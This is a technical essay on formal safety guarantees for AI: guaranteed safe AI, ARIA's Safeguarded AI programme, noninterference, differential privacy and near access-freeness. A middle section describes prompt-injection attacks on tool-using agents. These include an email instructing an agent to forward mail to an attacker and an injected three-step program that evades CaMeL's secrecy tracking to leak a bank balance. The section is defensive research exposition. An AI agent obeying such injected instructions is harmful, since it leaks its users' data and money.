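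Critics of guaranteed safe AI also raise practical objections. Engineers have no proof that a car or drone in use today will never hurt anyone, even though such a proof would be worth a great deal of money. Predicting what a new virus does to a body would require models of biology that don't exist and measurements of that body that nobody can take. A chatbot's answer may reach anyone, so it isn't clear whose behaviour to model. And someone who receives a proof about a machine still has to establish that their machine is the one the proof describes.

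### Uncertain models, cautious bounds and narrow tasks

One reply is to include the uncertainty in the guarantee. In a simple case given by Dalrymple and colleagues, a proof covers n steps, and the world model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step. One should then believe that the requirement will hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Over 1,000 steps, that bound is only 37% if ε is one in a thousand, but 99.9% if ε is one in a million. However, ε measures how well the model fits the world, so people have to estimate it from experience.

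For human behaviour, they suggest a model that lists everything a person might do, without probabilities. The verifier would have to show that the system is safe in every case. This works well for a car, which can keep its distance from a pedestrian who might step in any direction, but badly for advice. If the model allows readers with any skills and any equipment, nearly every useful page of chemistry will help at least one of them cause harm, and the only chatbot that passes is one that refuses to discuss chemistry. Narrowing the set of readers would again require knowing who they are.

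Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world that could be mistaken, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair answer to people who prefer testing, since they also assume that their tests resemble real use, but it doesn't show that anyone can write such a model. They argue further that an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably only if the world can be modelled accurately. That argument is about systems that escape human control, and it is weaker when the danger is a person with instructions written by an AI system, because the system can write them without predicting what the person will do.

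Their best reply is to choose narrower tasks. They suggest machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in a certain place, and DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Whether the synthesizer requirement needs a model of the human body depends on its wording. If "certain pathogens" means a fixed list of sequences, the requirement concerns only strings written in a four-letter alphabet, and no such model is needed. Elsewhere in the same paper, the synthesizer must reject any sequence that, according to a model of how molecular structure relates to disease, could be used to produce pathogens or toxic chemicals. The critics' objection about biology applies to this broader version but mostly not to the narrow one.

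A synthesizer with a verified list would also block one route to a weapon, regardless of what a chatbot had told its user. This follows the advice of Seshia and colleagues to specify the larger system when a component's task is hard to define. The synthesizer would block only the items on the list, and would stop only people who have to use such a machine.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach since 2024. According to its original thesis, ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

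Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) why the programme cancelled a competition to fund a team that would train specialized AI for the purpose. General models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary skills without ARIA's help. The programme would instead broaden its software toolkit, which had focused on controlling physical systems, to cover software and hardware verification, systems of several AI agents, and more informal knowledge. His leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and air traffic control.

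A new director wrote version 2.0 of the thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann says that £18 million was moved to the toolkit. She also reports that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. It begins with cybersecurity, then moves to concurrent software, hardware and embedded systems, and then to physical systems such as energy and transport networks. For cybersecurity, she cites an earlier American programme whose verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

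These choices are indirect evidence about specifications. The stated reasons for the changes are the speed of AI progress, the urgency of cyberattacks and the state of international politics, and neither director says that world models have failed. Ammann still funds theory meant to extend formal modelling to richer systems. But the work starts with programs, whose requirements people can already write formally, and moves towards systems that are harder to describe. Ammann says that verifiers may have to check scientific models of epidemics, ecosystems or the economy for consistency instead of correctness, which is close to Smith's description of what such proofs achieve.

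Ammann's example of a specification is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing, which has the same form as a limit on uplift. Her list of possible applications includes cryptographic libraries, medical devices, vaccine supply chains and climate prediction, but nothing on the list concerns what a language model's answers enable a reader to do.

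## The case for comparing runs: noninterference

Computer security researchers long ago wanted a guarantee that a program does not reveal a secret, a goal that seems about as hard to define as "gives no help with a weapon". A program can reveal a password by printing it, by printing it backwards, or by sending an email only if the password begins with "a", and nobody can list all the ways. The researchers compared two runs of the program instead of defining "reveal". If the runs differ only in the secret and an outsider sees exactly the same thing both times, the outsider has learned nothing about the secret, however cleverly they interpret the output. This comparison doesn't require anyone to judge the text or model the reader.

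### The 1982 definition and a two-run version

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, describe a system as a machine with states. Users issue commands that change the state, and what each user sees depends on the current state. Let w be a sequence of commands, each marked with the user who issued it, and let out_u(w) be what user u sees after the system has carried out w. For a group of users G, let P_G(w) be the sequence that remains after deleting every command from a member of G. Then G does not interfere with another group G′ if

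for every w and every u in G′, out_u(w) = out_u(P_G(w)).

The same idea applies to sets of commands. For example, suppose the commands that create, write, modify or delete a file must not interfere with a user u. If the file did not exist at the start, the system must keep reporting to u that it doesn't exist, whatever other users do with those commands.

*Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides from Purdue University, lists the assumptions behind this definition: the system's initial state contains no sensitive information, such information enters only through commands, and users learn information only through outputs.

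For a deterministic program P with a secret input h and a public input l, a modern version is

for all h₁, h₂ and l, P(h₁, l) = P(h₂, l),

where the equals sign compares only what a public observer can see.

People still have to decide what is secret and who may see what. Goguen and Meseguer describe four stages: finding out what a community needs, writing those needs as a formal requirement, modelling the system, and verifying that the model meets the requirement. They call only the last stage purely mathematical.

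### A leak that no single run shows

In the following program, the secret is either 0 or 1.

```
public = 0
if secret == 1:
    public = 1
print(public)
```

No line copies the secret into the public variable, yet the program prints 0 when the secret is 0 and 1 when it is 1. The two runs print different values, so the program violates noninterference.

In one run, the secret is 1 and the program prints 1. A program that always prints 1 has a run with the same secret and output, but it reveals nothing. Whether the run is part of a leak depends on what the program would have printed for the other secret.

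Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, developed a general theory of such requirements. A trace is the sequence of states in one run, and an ordinary property is a set of permitted traces. "The system may not write to the network after reading a file" is an ordinary property, because a single trace can violate it. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, or a set of permitted systems. Every information-flow policy that Clarkson and Schneider investigated is a hyperproperty, and so is a limit on the mean response time over all runs. Standard temporal logics can refer to only one trace at a time, so Micinski, Rabe, Sánchez and colleagues (2014) designed logics that can refer to several at once.

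A system that satisfies a hyperproperty can stop satisfying it when a developer narrows the system's allowed behaviour. Clarkson and Schneider imagine a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whichever value the secret has. If a developer makes the system always output the secret bit, it still does only what the original system allowed, but its output now reveals the secret.

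A policy that compares only possible outputs is too weak for language models, because a model that can produce any string has the same possible outputs whatever the secret is. A useful policy has to compare output probabilities.

### Comparison with local robustness

Local robustness and noninterference have nearly the same form:

for all related inputs x and x′, f(x) and f(x′) look the same.

Local robustness compares one input x with the members of its perturbation set. In noninterference, x can be any input, and x′ matches it on everything except the secret. The secret may change by any amount, so there is no radius to choose.

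The more important difference is how people define the relation between inputs. The designer of a staff database knows which field holds the salary, so they can define "the same except for the salary" exactly. Researchers have no exact definition of "means the same as this sentence", so they approximate it with synonym lists and edit distances.

The database relation also stays correct over several steps. If two records differ only in salary, and the second differs from a third only in salary, then the first and third differ only in salary. Repeated rewording, however, can change the meaning. Jia and colleagues found that a chain of synonyms connects "good" with "terrible", so a classifier whose answer stayed the same at every step would have to give both words the same label.

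### Labels and type systems

Testing every pair of runs is impractical, so most tools attach labels to data instead. The simplest scheme has the labels "public" and "secret", and anything computed from secret data is labeled secret. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also uses labels that list permitted readers. If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one document and Bob, Carla and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carla may read a text that combines them.

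A type system checks the labels before the program runs. It allows an assignment only if the variable's label is at least as restrictive as the labels of the data on the right-hand side and of every condition that decides whether the line runs. In the program above, the third line assigns to a public variable but runs only if the secret is 1, so the type system rejects it. The check needs only the program's text, because a general proof shows that every program that passes the check satisfies noninterference.

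Like the verifiers that enclose a circle in a box, this check is sound but rejects some harmless programs. If both branches set the public variable to 1, the program reveals nothing, but the type system still rejects it.

### Password checkers and declassification

Strict noninterference also rules out programs that people need. A password checker has to respond differently to right and wrong guesses, so its output depends on the password. Even when a guess is rejected, an attacker learns that it isn't the password.

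The usual repair is declassification, which marks particular places where a program may release information about a secret. For a password checker, the programmer would permit only the yes-or-no result. But someone has to decide which releases are acceptable, and that depends on what the information means to people. Purdue University's course notes *Noninterference and nondeducability* call such policies impractical to write because they take programmers too much work and because many of the decisions belong to end users.

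A trained model can make the decision instead. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a defence for assistants that handle personal records. A separate language model receives the protected records and a proposed message, and approves the message only if it judges the two semantically unrelated. The guarantee then depends on that model's judgment, although the model can at least compare the message directly with the secret.

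Another repair, quantitative information flow, measures how many bits of a secret an output reveals. The checker's answer to a single guess at a random four-digit PIN reveals about 0.0015 bits on average, because it is almost always "no". An attacker who gets 10,000 guesses learns the whole PIN, so limiting the bits revealed per run protects the PIN only if the number of runs is also limited.

*GIF* (2026) proposes a measure of how much information about one part of the input an observer could get from the output. It argues that this kind of measurement suits language models better than noninterference, because any token may weakly affect any later token. People must still choose how much leakage is too much, and they can't decide that from the number of bits alone, because one bit can be enough to disclose whether a patient has a disease.

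### CaMeL and FIDES

The main use of labels around language models is to protect agents, which are models that call tools such as email or banking software. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into something the agent will read. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of recent emails on a project, and one of the emails tells the agent to forward the top message in the mailbox to the attacker.

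To stop this, developers add integrity labels, which mark data as trusted or untrusted. Untrusted data must not influence consequential actions, just as secret data must not influence public outputs.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates planning from reading. One model writes the plan as a program, based on the user's request and without reading any untrusted data. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an interpreter runs this program and makes all the tool calls. A quarantined model reads the emails, but it has no tools and can only return values. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function uses these records to allow or deny the call.

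FIDES, from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, gives its planning model the results of tool calls as it works, but hides untrusted results in named variables. The planner can pass a variable to another tool without reading its contents. One policy permits a consequential tool call only if no untrusted data influenced it. A looser version could require a message's recipient to be trusted while allowing its text to depend on a web page. Another policy permits sending information only to people allowed to read it.

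Some tasks require the planner to know what a hidden text contains. FIDES can ask a quarantined model a question and restrict the answer to a fixed format. If it asks whether an email requests a meeting, the reply is "yes" or "no" and carries at most one bit. A policy can allow this because one bit leaves little room for an attacker's instructions. This approach uses quantitative information flow as a form of declassification.

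### What the guarantees cover

FIDES can enforce explicit secrecy but doesn't guarantee noninterference, which is a stronger property. Explicit secrecy prevents direct flows of secret data to public places, but it doesn't limit what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. The four-line program satisfies explicit secrecy. Costa and colleagues say that enforcing noninterference would amount to banning tools with public effects once the agent has called a tool that may read secrets.

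CaMeL does track secrets through branches, but it has no comparable proof. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a way around its tracking. In their example, an injected program tries to reveal whether a bank balance is above a threshold. It uses two variables, "tmp" and "rich", which both start as true:

1. If the balance is above the threshold, the program sets "tmp" to false.
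2. If "tmp" is still true, it sets "rich" to false.
3. If "rich" is still true, it emails the attacker.

When the balance is high, the program skips the assignment to "rich" in step 2. CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when an assignment to it runs, so "rich" stays public and the email goes out.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents. It stops a run if a branch that depends on a secret tries to change the public conversation with the model. They proved a probabilistic form of noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running, and checked the proof by computer. If a program always finishes, changing a secret does not change the probability of any public result. If a program may not finish, the distributions of public results before and after the change can differ, by a standard measure of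 distance, by at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing.

### Task success with and without checks

Both groups used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with prompt injections. Costa and colleagues tested agents built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. After they removed cases that the benchmark had scored incorrectly, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent.

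The table gives the percentage of banking tasks that agents completed when nobody was attacking them. Garby and colleagues wrote the Randori agent in their new language, which always enforces its checks.

| Agent | Model | Checks off | Checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (Costa and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 98.8 | 37.5 |
| FIDES (Costa and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 65.0 | 52.5 |
| CaMeL (Garby and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | 66.7 | 37.5 |
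| Randori (Garby and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | not applicable | 75.0 |

Switching on the checks lowered FIDES's score by 4.5 to 16.2 percentage points across the four task areas. The banking set has only 16 tasks, and the confidence intervals for CaMeL and Randori extend about 19 to 27 points either way, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Randori also enforces only some of CaMeL's policies.

Part of Randori's success comes from endorsement, the integrity counterpart of declassification. Its planning model may mark certain untrusted data as trusted, but only in the plan, before reading any of that data. With another model, Qwen3.7-plus, removing endorsement lowered the completion rate from 75.0% to 62.5%. Some tasks, such as reading a bill from a file and paying it, are impossible without endorsement.

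Other successors from 2026 try to reduce the number of tasks lost to these protections. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses a type system and lets a subagent call tools even after it has read untrusted data, as long as the labels permit the call. According to Garby and colleagues, its policies still reduced completed Slack tasks from 15 of 21 to 8. *APPA* (2026) lets an agent recover from a blocked call instead of stopping. In its tests, agents completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. Microsoft now offers FIDES as part of its Agent Framework.

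### What labels leave open about text

These defences control which data can influence which actions, but don't check whether text is true, useful or harmful. In FIDES, an instruction in a malicious email can make the quarantined model return an empty summary. The agent then sends the empty summary to the right person, and the default policy allows this because the email affected neither the choice of tool nor the recipient. Costa and colleagues count such a change to text as a successful injection only if it alters the agent's plan or breaks confidentiality.

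Attacks succeeded in two of the 1,296 attacked runs with Randori, both on the same task. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A genuine bill and a forged one in the same file have the same label, so a defence that relies on labels must block both or allow both. Garby and colleagues call this the semantic limit of information-flow defences, and note that similar cases remained in the evaluations of CaMeL, FIDES and another system.

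### Hazardous knowledge in a model's weights

Noninterference can protect hazardous information if somebody knows where it is. Suppose a laboratory keeps its dangerous protocols in a separate archive that an assistant can search. The laboratory could label the archive as restricted and require that answers to staff without clearance not depend on it. It would not need a general definition of danger, because the archive's curators have already chosen which documents to put there.

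A chatbot that learned a dangerous procedure in training has no such archive. If a user asks for the procedure and the model answers from its weights, FIDES treats both the request and the model as trusted and public. The answer therefore gets the same label, and every policy allows it.

Labeling the request differently wouldn't help, because two runs that differ in a secret input still use the same weights. A model that prints the same weapon recipe in both runs satisfies noninterference. The 1982 definition assumes that the initial state contains no sensitive information, but a trained model's initial state includes its weights, which may contain the recipe.

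If the hazardous training documents were treated as the secret input instead, the ordinary rule for labels would give every answer the most restrictive label of any document, because training mixes all the documents into the same weights. A single restricted paper would make even the model's answers about cooking restricted. Differential privacy avoids this by allowing a small, measured difference between models trained with and without a particular piece of data.

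A model that has never seen the restricted documents might still work out their contents from permitted textbooks. Goguen and Meseguer call this the aggregation problem, in which someone infers unauthorized information from authorized information, and they say their approach does not address it.

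## Differential privacy as a guarantee about what can be learned

Statistics offices face the aggregation problem whenever they publish a table. A table of average incomes by village and occupation contains no names, but in a village with one dentist it reveals the dentist's income. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about an individual that they couldn't learn without it.

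A year later, the US Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology adopted his formal definition of disclosure in its *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978). Under this definition, a publication discloses something if readers can determine a person's data more accurately with it than without it. But the committee observed that any table about a population is likely to reduce uncertainty about its members. It warned against trying to remove all risk, because that would curtail the publication of statistics, perhaps completely.

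Like noninterference, Dalenius's goal compares two situations, so it does not require a list of sensitive facts. But nobody knew whether a useful database could meet it.

### Semantic security

Cryptographers had more success with a similar goal. In *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), Goldwasser and Micali required that anything someone can efficiently compute about a message with its ciphertext, they can also efficiently compute without the ciphertext. This property is now called semantic security.

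Earlier public-key schemes lacked semantic security because they always encrypted a given message the same way. An eavesdropper who expected either "yes" or "no" could encrypt both words with the public key and see which result matched the intercepted message. Goldwasser and Micali also had in mind card games played over the telephone, where learning even the colour of an opponent's card would spoil the game. Their scheme encrypts one bit at a time and uses coin tosses to choose among many possible encodings of a 0 or a 1.

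"Probabilistic Encryption" proved that, under its encryption scheme, an encrypted message does not help an eavesdropper guess any property of the original, so nobody has to decide which properties matter. If 70% of messages say "yes", for example, an eavesdropper can do no better than always guessing "yes", which is right 70% of the time. The proof assumes that the eavesdropper's computing power is limited and that a certain problem in number theory is hard.

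### Why a useful database cannot meet Dalenius's goal

In *Differential Privacy* (2006), Dwork published a proof that a database cannot have the corresponding property and still be useful. She had found the proof with Moni Naor, and their *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (2010) gives a fuller version.

In their example, the exact height of the American radio presenter Terry Gross is secret, and a database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone already knows that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, which reveals little on its own. If the database gives the Lithuanian average as 66 inches, that person learns that she is 64 inches tall.

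The proof shows that side information of this kind exists for any useful database:

1. A database is useful only if it teaches readers some answers that they couldn't have predicted. Write those answers as a string of bits, w.
2. Take a secret y about some person. From w, compute a string r of the same length that looks random to anyone who doesn't know w.
3. Let the side information be y ⊕ r, which is y with a bit flipped wherever r has a 1, together with the recipe for computing r from w.

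For example, if y is 1011 and r is 0110, the side information is 1101. Without the database, every r is about equally likely, so a reader learns almost nothing about y from 1101. A reader who consults the database learns w, computes r, and flips the same bits back to recover 1011.

Adding noise to the database's answers doesn't prevent this. Dwork and Naor use an error-correcting technique that recovers the same r from any answers close enough to w. The proof doesn't cover a database that returns only blanks or random numbers, but such a database would be useless.

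Dwork and Naor argue that no useful database can rule out disclosure for every reader, whatever the reader already knows. They concede that the adversary in the proof is arguably contrived, and they don't conclude that people should stop trying to limit disclosure. Encryption avoids the problem because only the intended recipient has the key, so the same encrypted message can inform the recipient and be useless to an eavesdropper. With a database, the legitimate user and the attacker receive the same answers and may be the same person.

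### The comparative definition

In the height example, a reader can learn Terry Gross's height even if her data is not in the database, so removing her data would not have protected her. Dwork therefore replaced Dalenius's goal with the weaker requirement that a reader be almost as likely to learn any given thing whether or not a particular person's data is in the database.

The exact definition goes back to a 2006 paper by Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith. In the journal version, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, call two datasets neighbours if one consists of the other plus one person's data. A randomized procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

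Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The probabilities come only from the random choices that M makes. The condition applies in both directions, so adding or removing one person can multiply or divide the probability of any output by at most e^ε. That factor is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 3 for ε = ln 3 (about 1.1), and 7.4 for ε = 2. Some researchers instead call two datasets neighbours if one person's data has been replaced. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so if M satisfies the add-or-remove definition with ε, it satisfies the replacement definition with 2ε.

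With ε = 0, the output has the same distribution for every dataset. This is noninterference with the data as the secret, and it makes the output useless. A positive ε far below 1/n, where n is the number of people in the dataset, is also too strict. Removing people one at a time empties the dataset in n steps, and the probabilities change by at most a factor of e^(nε) in total. For such a small ε, that factor is close to 1, so the output hardly depends on the data.

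The definition limits the ratio of two probabilities because a limit on their difference would be too weak. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) describes a procedure that picks one person at random and publishes that person's record. With a million people, changing one record alters the probability of any output by at most one in a million, yet the procedure exposes somebody every time it runs. It violates differential privacy for every ε, because the probability of publishing Alice's true record is positive when that record is in the data and zero when a different one replaces it.

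Two further properties make the definition practical. The first is composition, which means that the values of ε add up when several procedures use the same person's data. If two hospitals treat the same patient and each publishes statistics with ε = 0.5, the patient has a guarantee of ε = 1 against someone who reads both. The second is that nothing anyone computes from the output can weaken the guarantee, whatever other information or computing power they have. The definition therefore doesn't require a model of the reader, which the attempt to specify uplift needed but lacked.

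### A survey with coin tosses

Social scientists used a method with this property, called randomized response, decades before the definition existed. Each person tosses a coin before answering a sensitive yes-or-no question. On heads, they tell the truth. On tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. They give the true answer with probability 3/4 and the false one with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3.

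Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that Alice has used an illegal drug, and then sees that she answered "yes". By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

(0.1 × 0.75) / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25) = 0.25.

If Alice answered "no", the probability falls to about 3.6%. More generally, *What does ε-differential privacy mean?* explains that the output can multiply the odds between two neighbouring datasets by at most e^ε. Here, a "yes" raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%, and no analysis of her answer can raise it further.

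Composition matters when the researchers repeat the question. If Alice tosses fresh coins and says "yes" again, the odds triple once more and the probability rises to 50%. After a third "yes" it is 75%.

The survey still produces useful totals. If 10,000 people take part, doubling the number of "yes" answers and subtracting 5,000 gives an estimate of the number of drug users. The standard deviation of the error is about 87 people. An organization that everyone trusts with their true answers could get a much more accurate total by counting the true "yes" answers and adding random noise to the count. The amount of noise depends on the count's sensitivity, which is the most that one person's answer can change it. Here the sensitivity is 1, and for ε = ln 3 the standard deviation of the noise is only about 1.3 people, however many take part.

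### The smoker who took no part in the study

The 25% limit applies to what Alice's own answer adds, not to what a reader may end up believing about her. Kasiviswanathan and Smith give the example of a health insurer that learns from a clinical study that smoking is linked to lung disease, then raises premiums for all smokers. Alice smokes, so she pays more even if she was never in the study.

The study violated Alice's privacy by Dalenius's standard, because the insurer learned something about her that it could not have learned without the study. It did not violate her privacy under differential privacy, because the insurer would have drawn almost the same conclusion without her data. Kasiviswanathan and Smith make this precise by comparing what a reader believes after seeing the real output with what the same reader would believe if that output had come from a dataset without the person's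 data. For ε = 0.05, the probabilities the reader assigns to any claim in the two cases differ by at most about 0.1.

They compare two beliefs that a reader might hold after seeing the published results, whereas Dalenius compared the reader's beliefs before and after seeing them. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which applies these ideas to the 2020 US census, rejects the before-and-after comparison because it would count learning general facts, such as that smoking causes cancer, as a privacy violation.

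This is a reasonable choice for statistics, because the purpose of a study is to discover facts like the link with lung disease, and Alice could not have avoided the higher premium by staying out of it. But the premium is still a loss to her, and the definition doesn't count it. Dwork acknowledges that bad disclosures can still occur. Researchers could prove the guarantee because they stopped trying to limit everything a reader can learn about a person and limited only what depends on that person's data.

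### Records that depend on each other

The comparison means less when other people's records also contain information about the same person. Suppose a contagious disease has infected either all five members of Alice's household or none of them, and a reader thinks the chance of infection is 10%. Each member answers by randomized response, and all five say "yes". The odds rise by a factor of 3^5, or 243, so the probability that Alice is ill becomes about 96%. Without her answer, the other four would have raised it to 90%. Her own answer only triples the odds, as the guarantee allows, but the reader could already infer from the others' answers that she is probably ill.

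Kifer and Machanavajjhala examine this weakness in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011). In one of their examples, Bob's presence in a social network may lead his friends to become friends with each other. Deleting Bob's own record leaves those friendships in the data, so comparing the data with and without his record understates the difference he made. They argue that nobody can guarantee both privacy and usefulness without assumptions about how the data were generated. They later developed a more general framework in which a system's designer specifies which secrets to protect and what attackers might plausibly believe. This framework handles dependent records better, but it again requires a model of the attacker, which differential privacy had made unnecessary.

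Dwork's definition extends to groups. If a secret depends on c people's data, removing all of it changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^(cε). For the household, that factor is 243. The bound grows so quickly with c that it is useful only for small groups, and applying it requires knowing who belongs to the group.

### Secrets in ordinary language

In text, it is hard even to define one person's data. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown et al., 2022) argues that private information in text has no clear boundaries and is often shared and repeated by several people. Suppose Alice tells two friends that she is pregnant. They discuss it with each other, someone congratulates her, and a colleague asks who will cover for her in the spring. The secret now appears in several people's messages, including some that mention neither Alice nor a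 pregnancy.

A developer who wants to train a model privately on these messages must choose whether the unit by which neighbouring datasets differ is a message, a conversation or a user. If the unit is a message with ε = 0.5 and 20 messages bear on the secret, the group bound allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. If the unit is a user, Alice's own messages are well protected, but her friends' messages about her count as the friends' data. No choice of unit corresponds to all the messages that give away the pregnancy, and finding those messages would require someone to understand them.

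Whether a message is private also depends on who hears it. Alice may be happy for her doctor to know, but not her employer. Brown and colleagues conclude that protecting data is not the same as preserving privacy, and that existing methods do not reliably ensure privacy. In their view, the only way to preserve it is to train only on text that people intended to be public. This avoids the problem of units, but someone still has to judge which text people intended to be public.

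### Private training in 2025 and 2026

Developers can train whole language models with differential privacy. In ordinary training, each example contributes to the updates of the model's weights. Private training limits the size of each contribution and adds random noise to their sum. Nothing computed from the trained model weakens the guarantee, so people can ask it any number of questions without using up more ε.

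Such training usually satisfies a looser definition, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. Roughly, δ allows for rare outputs whose probabilities change by more than the factor e^ε. Kasiviswanathan and Smith show that the guarantee keeps its meaning if δ is smaller than about ε²/n.

Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) presents a 1-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy from the start, on the same data mixture as the company's Gemma 2 models. The developers called it the largest open-weight model trained this way at the time. Many earlier projects had applied differential privacy only to fine-tuning, the last stage of training. The developers warn that calling those models "private" creates a false sense of security, because the much larger body of text used in the first stage remains at risk.

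VaultGemma's guarantee has ε of at most 2 and δ of about one in ten billion, and the protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Leaving δ aside, a secret that appears in one sequence can raise a reader's estimate that the secret is true from 10% to at most 45%. If it appears in three sequences, the limit is 98%. Because the guarantee protects sequences rather than people, it is weak for a person whose details recur in many documents.

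Differential privacy greatly reduces model quality. Google put VaultGemma roughly level with non-private models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) addresses the possibility that private models also state more falsehoods. Privacy and accuracy might conflict because a model that must not depend on any single sequence can't learn a fact that appears in only one, so it has to decline or guess when asked about that fact.

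### The same inequality as a robustness certificate

Differential privacy limits how much an output can change when a small part of the input changes. Local robustness also concerns small input changes, and *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018) uses this similarity in a method called PixelDP. The image takes the place of the database, and two images are neighbours if they lie within a fixed distance of each other.

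PixelDP adds a layer of random noise to an image classifier. As in the survey, the amount of noise depends on sensitivity, which here means how far the noise layer's inputs can move when the image changes by the allowed distance. The layers after the noise cannot weaken the guarantee, so PixelDP doesn't need to track bounds through them.

Let E_k(x) be the average score of label k over many draws of noise, with scores between 0 and 1. For any neighbouring image x′, the inequality gives

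E_k(x′) ≥ (E_k(x) − δ) / e^ε and E_i(x′) ≤ e^ε × E_i(x) + δ.

The winning label k therefore stays ahead of another label i if

E_k(x) > e^(2ε) × E_i(x) + (1 + e^ε)δ.

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, the multiplier is about 2.72. A label with an average score of 0.7 is certified against a runner-up with 0.2, since 2.72 × 0.2 is about 0.54, but not against a runner-up with 0.3, because that would require a score above 0.82.

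Like random deletion of words, PixelDP estimates the averages from repeated runs and uses confidence bounds. But random deletion limits the difference between scores instead of their ratio. Limiting the difference is enough for robustness but not for privacy, as the procedure that publishes one random record shows.

In 2021, a method called WordDP adapted the idea to text. Two sentences are neighbours if a limited number of synonym swaps turns one into the other. The classifier's answer is again random, so that neighbouring sentences get similar average scores. Like the interval-bound certificates for synonym swaps, WordDP's certificates depend on the quality of the synonym list.

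## Applying comparison to harmful content from language models

Differential privacy compares two situations that differ only in one person's data. The limit on uplift similarly compares a person's chance of completing a harmful task with and without the model, and allows the model to raise that chance by at most a stated amount, τ. Neither probability has been defined yet.

One can avoid estimating them by comparing the model M with a reference model S that people accept as safe. Suppose that for every prompt x and every answer y,

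M(y|x) ≤ 2^k × S(y|x).

Let s(y) be the chance that a given reader succeeds after reading y. The reader's overall chance with M is the sum of M(y|x) × s(y) over all answers, which is at most 2^k times the same sum for S. This bound holds for any values of s(y), so nobody needs to know them. With k = 1, a reader with a 1% chance after an answer from S has at most a 2% chance after an answer from M.

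The factor applies to a single answer and can grow to 2^(kn) over n answers. The baseline is a reader who uses S, not one who uses no model, so if S itself raised someone's chance from 1% to 20%, M could raise it to 40% and still satisfy the inequality.

### Near access-freeness

Researchers first proposed such a comparison for copyright. In US law, a copyright holder must show that the defendant had access to the protected work and that the two works are substantially similar. Two poets who independently write the same poem have not copied each other. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) therefore compares a model with one that never had access to the work.

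For each protected work C, let safe_C be a model whose training data did not include C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every C, every prompt x and every answer y,

p(y|x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y|x).

Adding this up over all answers that resemble C shows that p is at most 2^k times as likely to copy C as safe_C is. A model that has never seen a long text is extremely unlikely to reproduce it. If that chance is 2^−200 and k is 10, p copies the text with probability at most 2^−190.

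Unlike differential privacy, this inequality applies in only one direction, and it limits the model's answers rather than its weights. A model whose weights contain the entire training set can satisfy the inequality as long as it never outputs the protected parts. The guarantee would therefore offer little protection against hazardous knowledge in a model that anyone can download and retrain.

To build such a model, Vyas and colleagues split the training data in half so that each protected work is in only one half. They train one model on each half, q₁ and q₂, and combine them by giving every answer a probability proportional to the smaller of q₁(y|x) and q₂(y|x). Suppose that half the time q₁ prints one memorized text and q₂ prints another, and that they otherwise behave identically. The smaller probability is zero for both memorized texts, so the combined model never prints either, and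 k is only 1. If the same text were in both halves, both models could memorize it and the combined model would still print it.

Vyas and colleagues also give a method that works with any model p. It draws an answer from p, accepts it only if log₂(p(y|x)/q(y|x)) is at most k for every reference model q, and otherwise draws again. If it accepts a share ν of the draws, the guarantee holds with k + log₂(1/ν) in place of k, so rejecting half the draws raises the bound by one bit.

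People still have to choose an acceptable k and decide which training items give access to which works. The definition also allows p to print a whole copyrighted text if the user types it into the prompt and asks for it, because safe_C prints it too. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable, since nobody blames a word processor when someone pastes a text into it.

### Objections from copyright law

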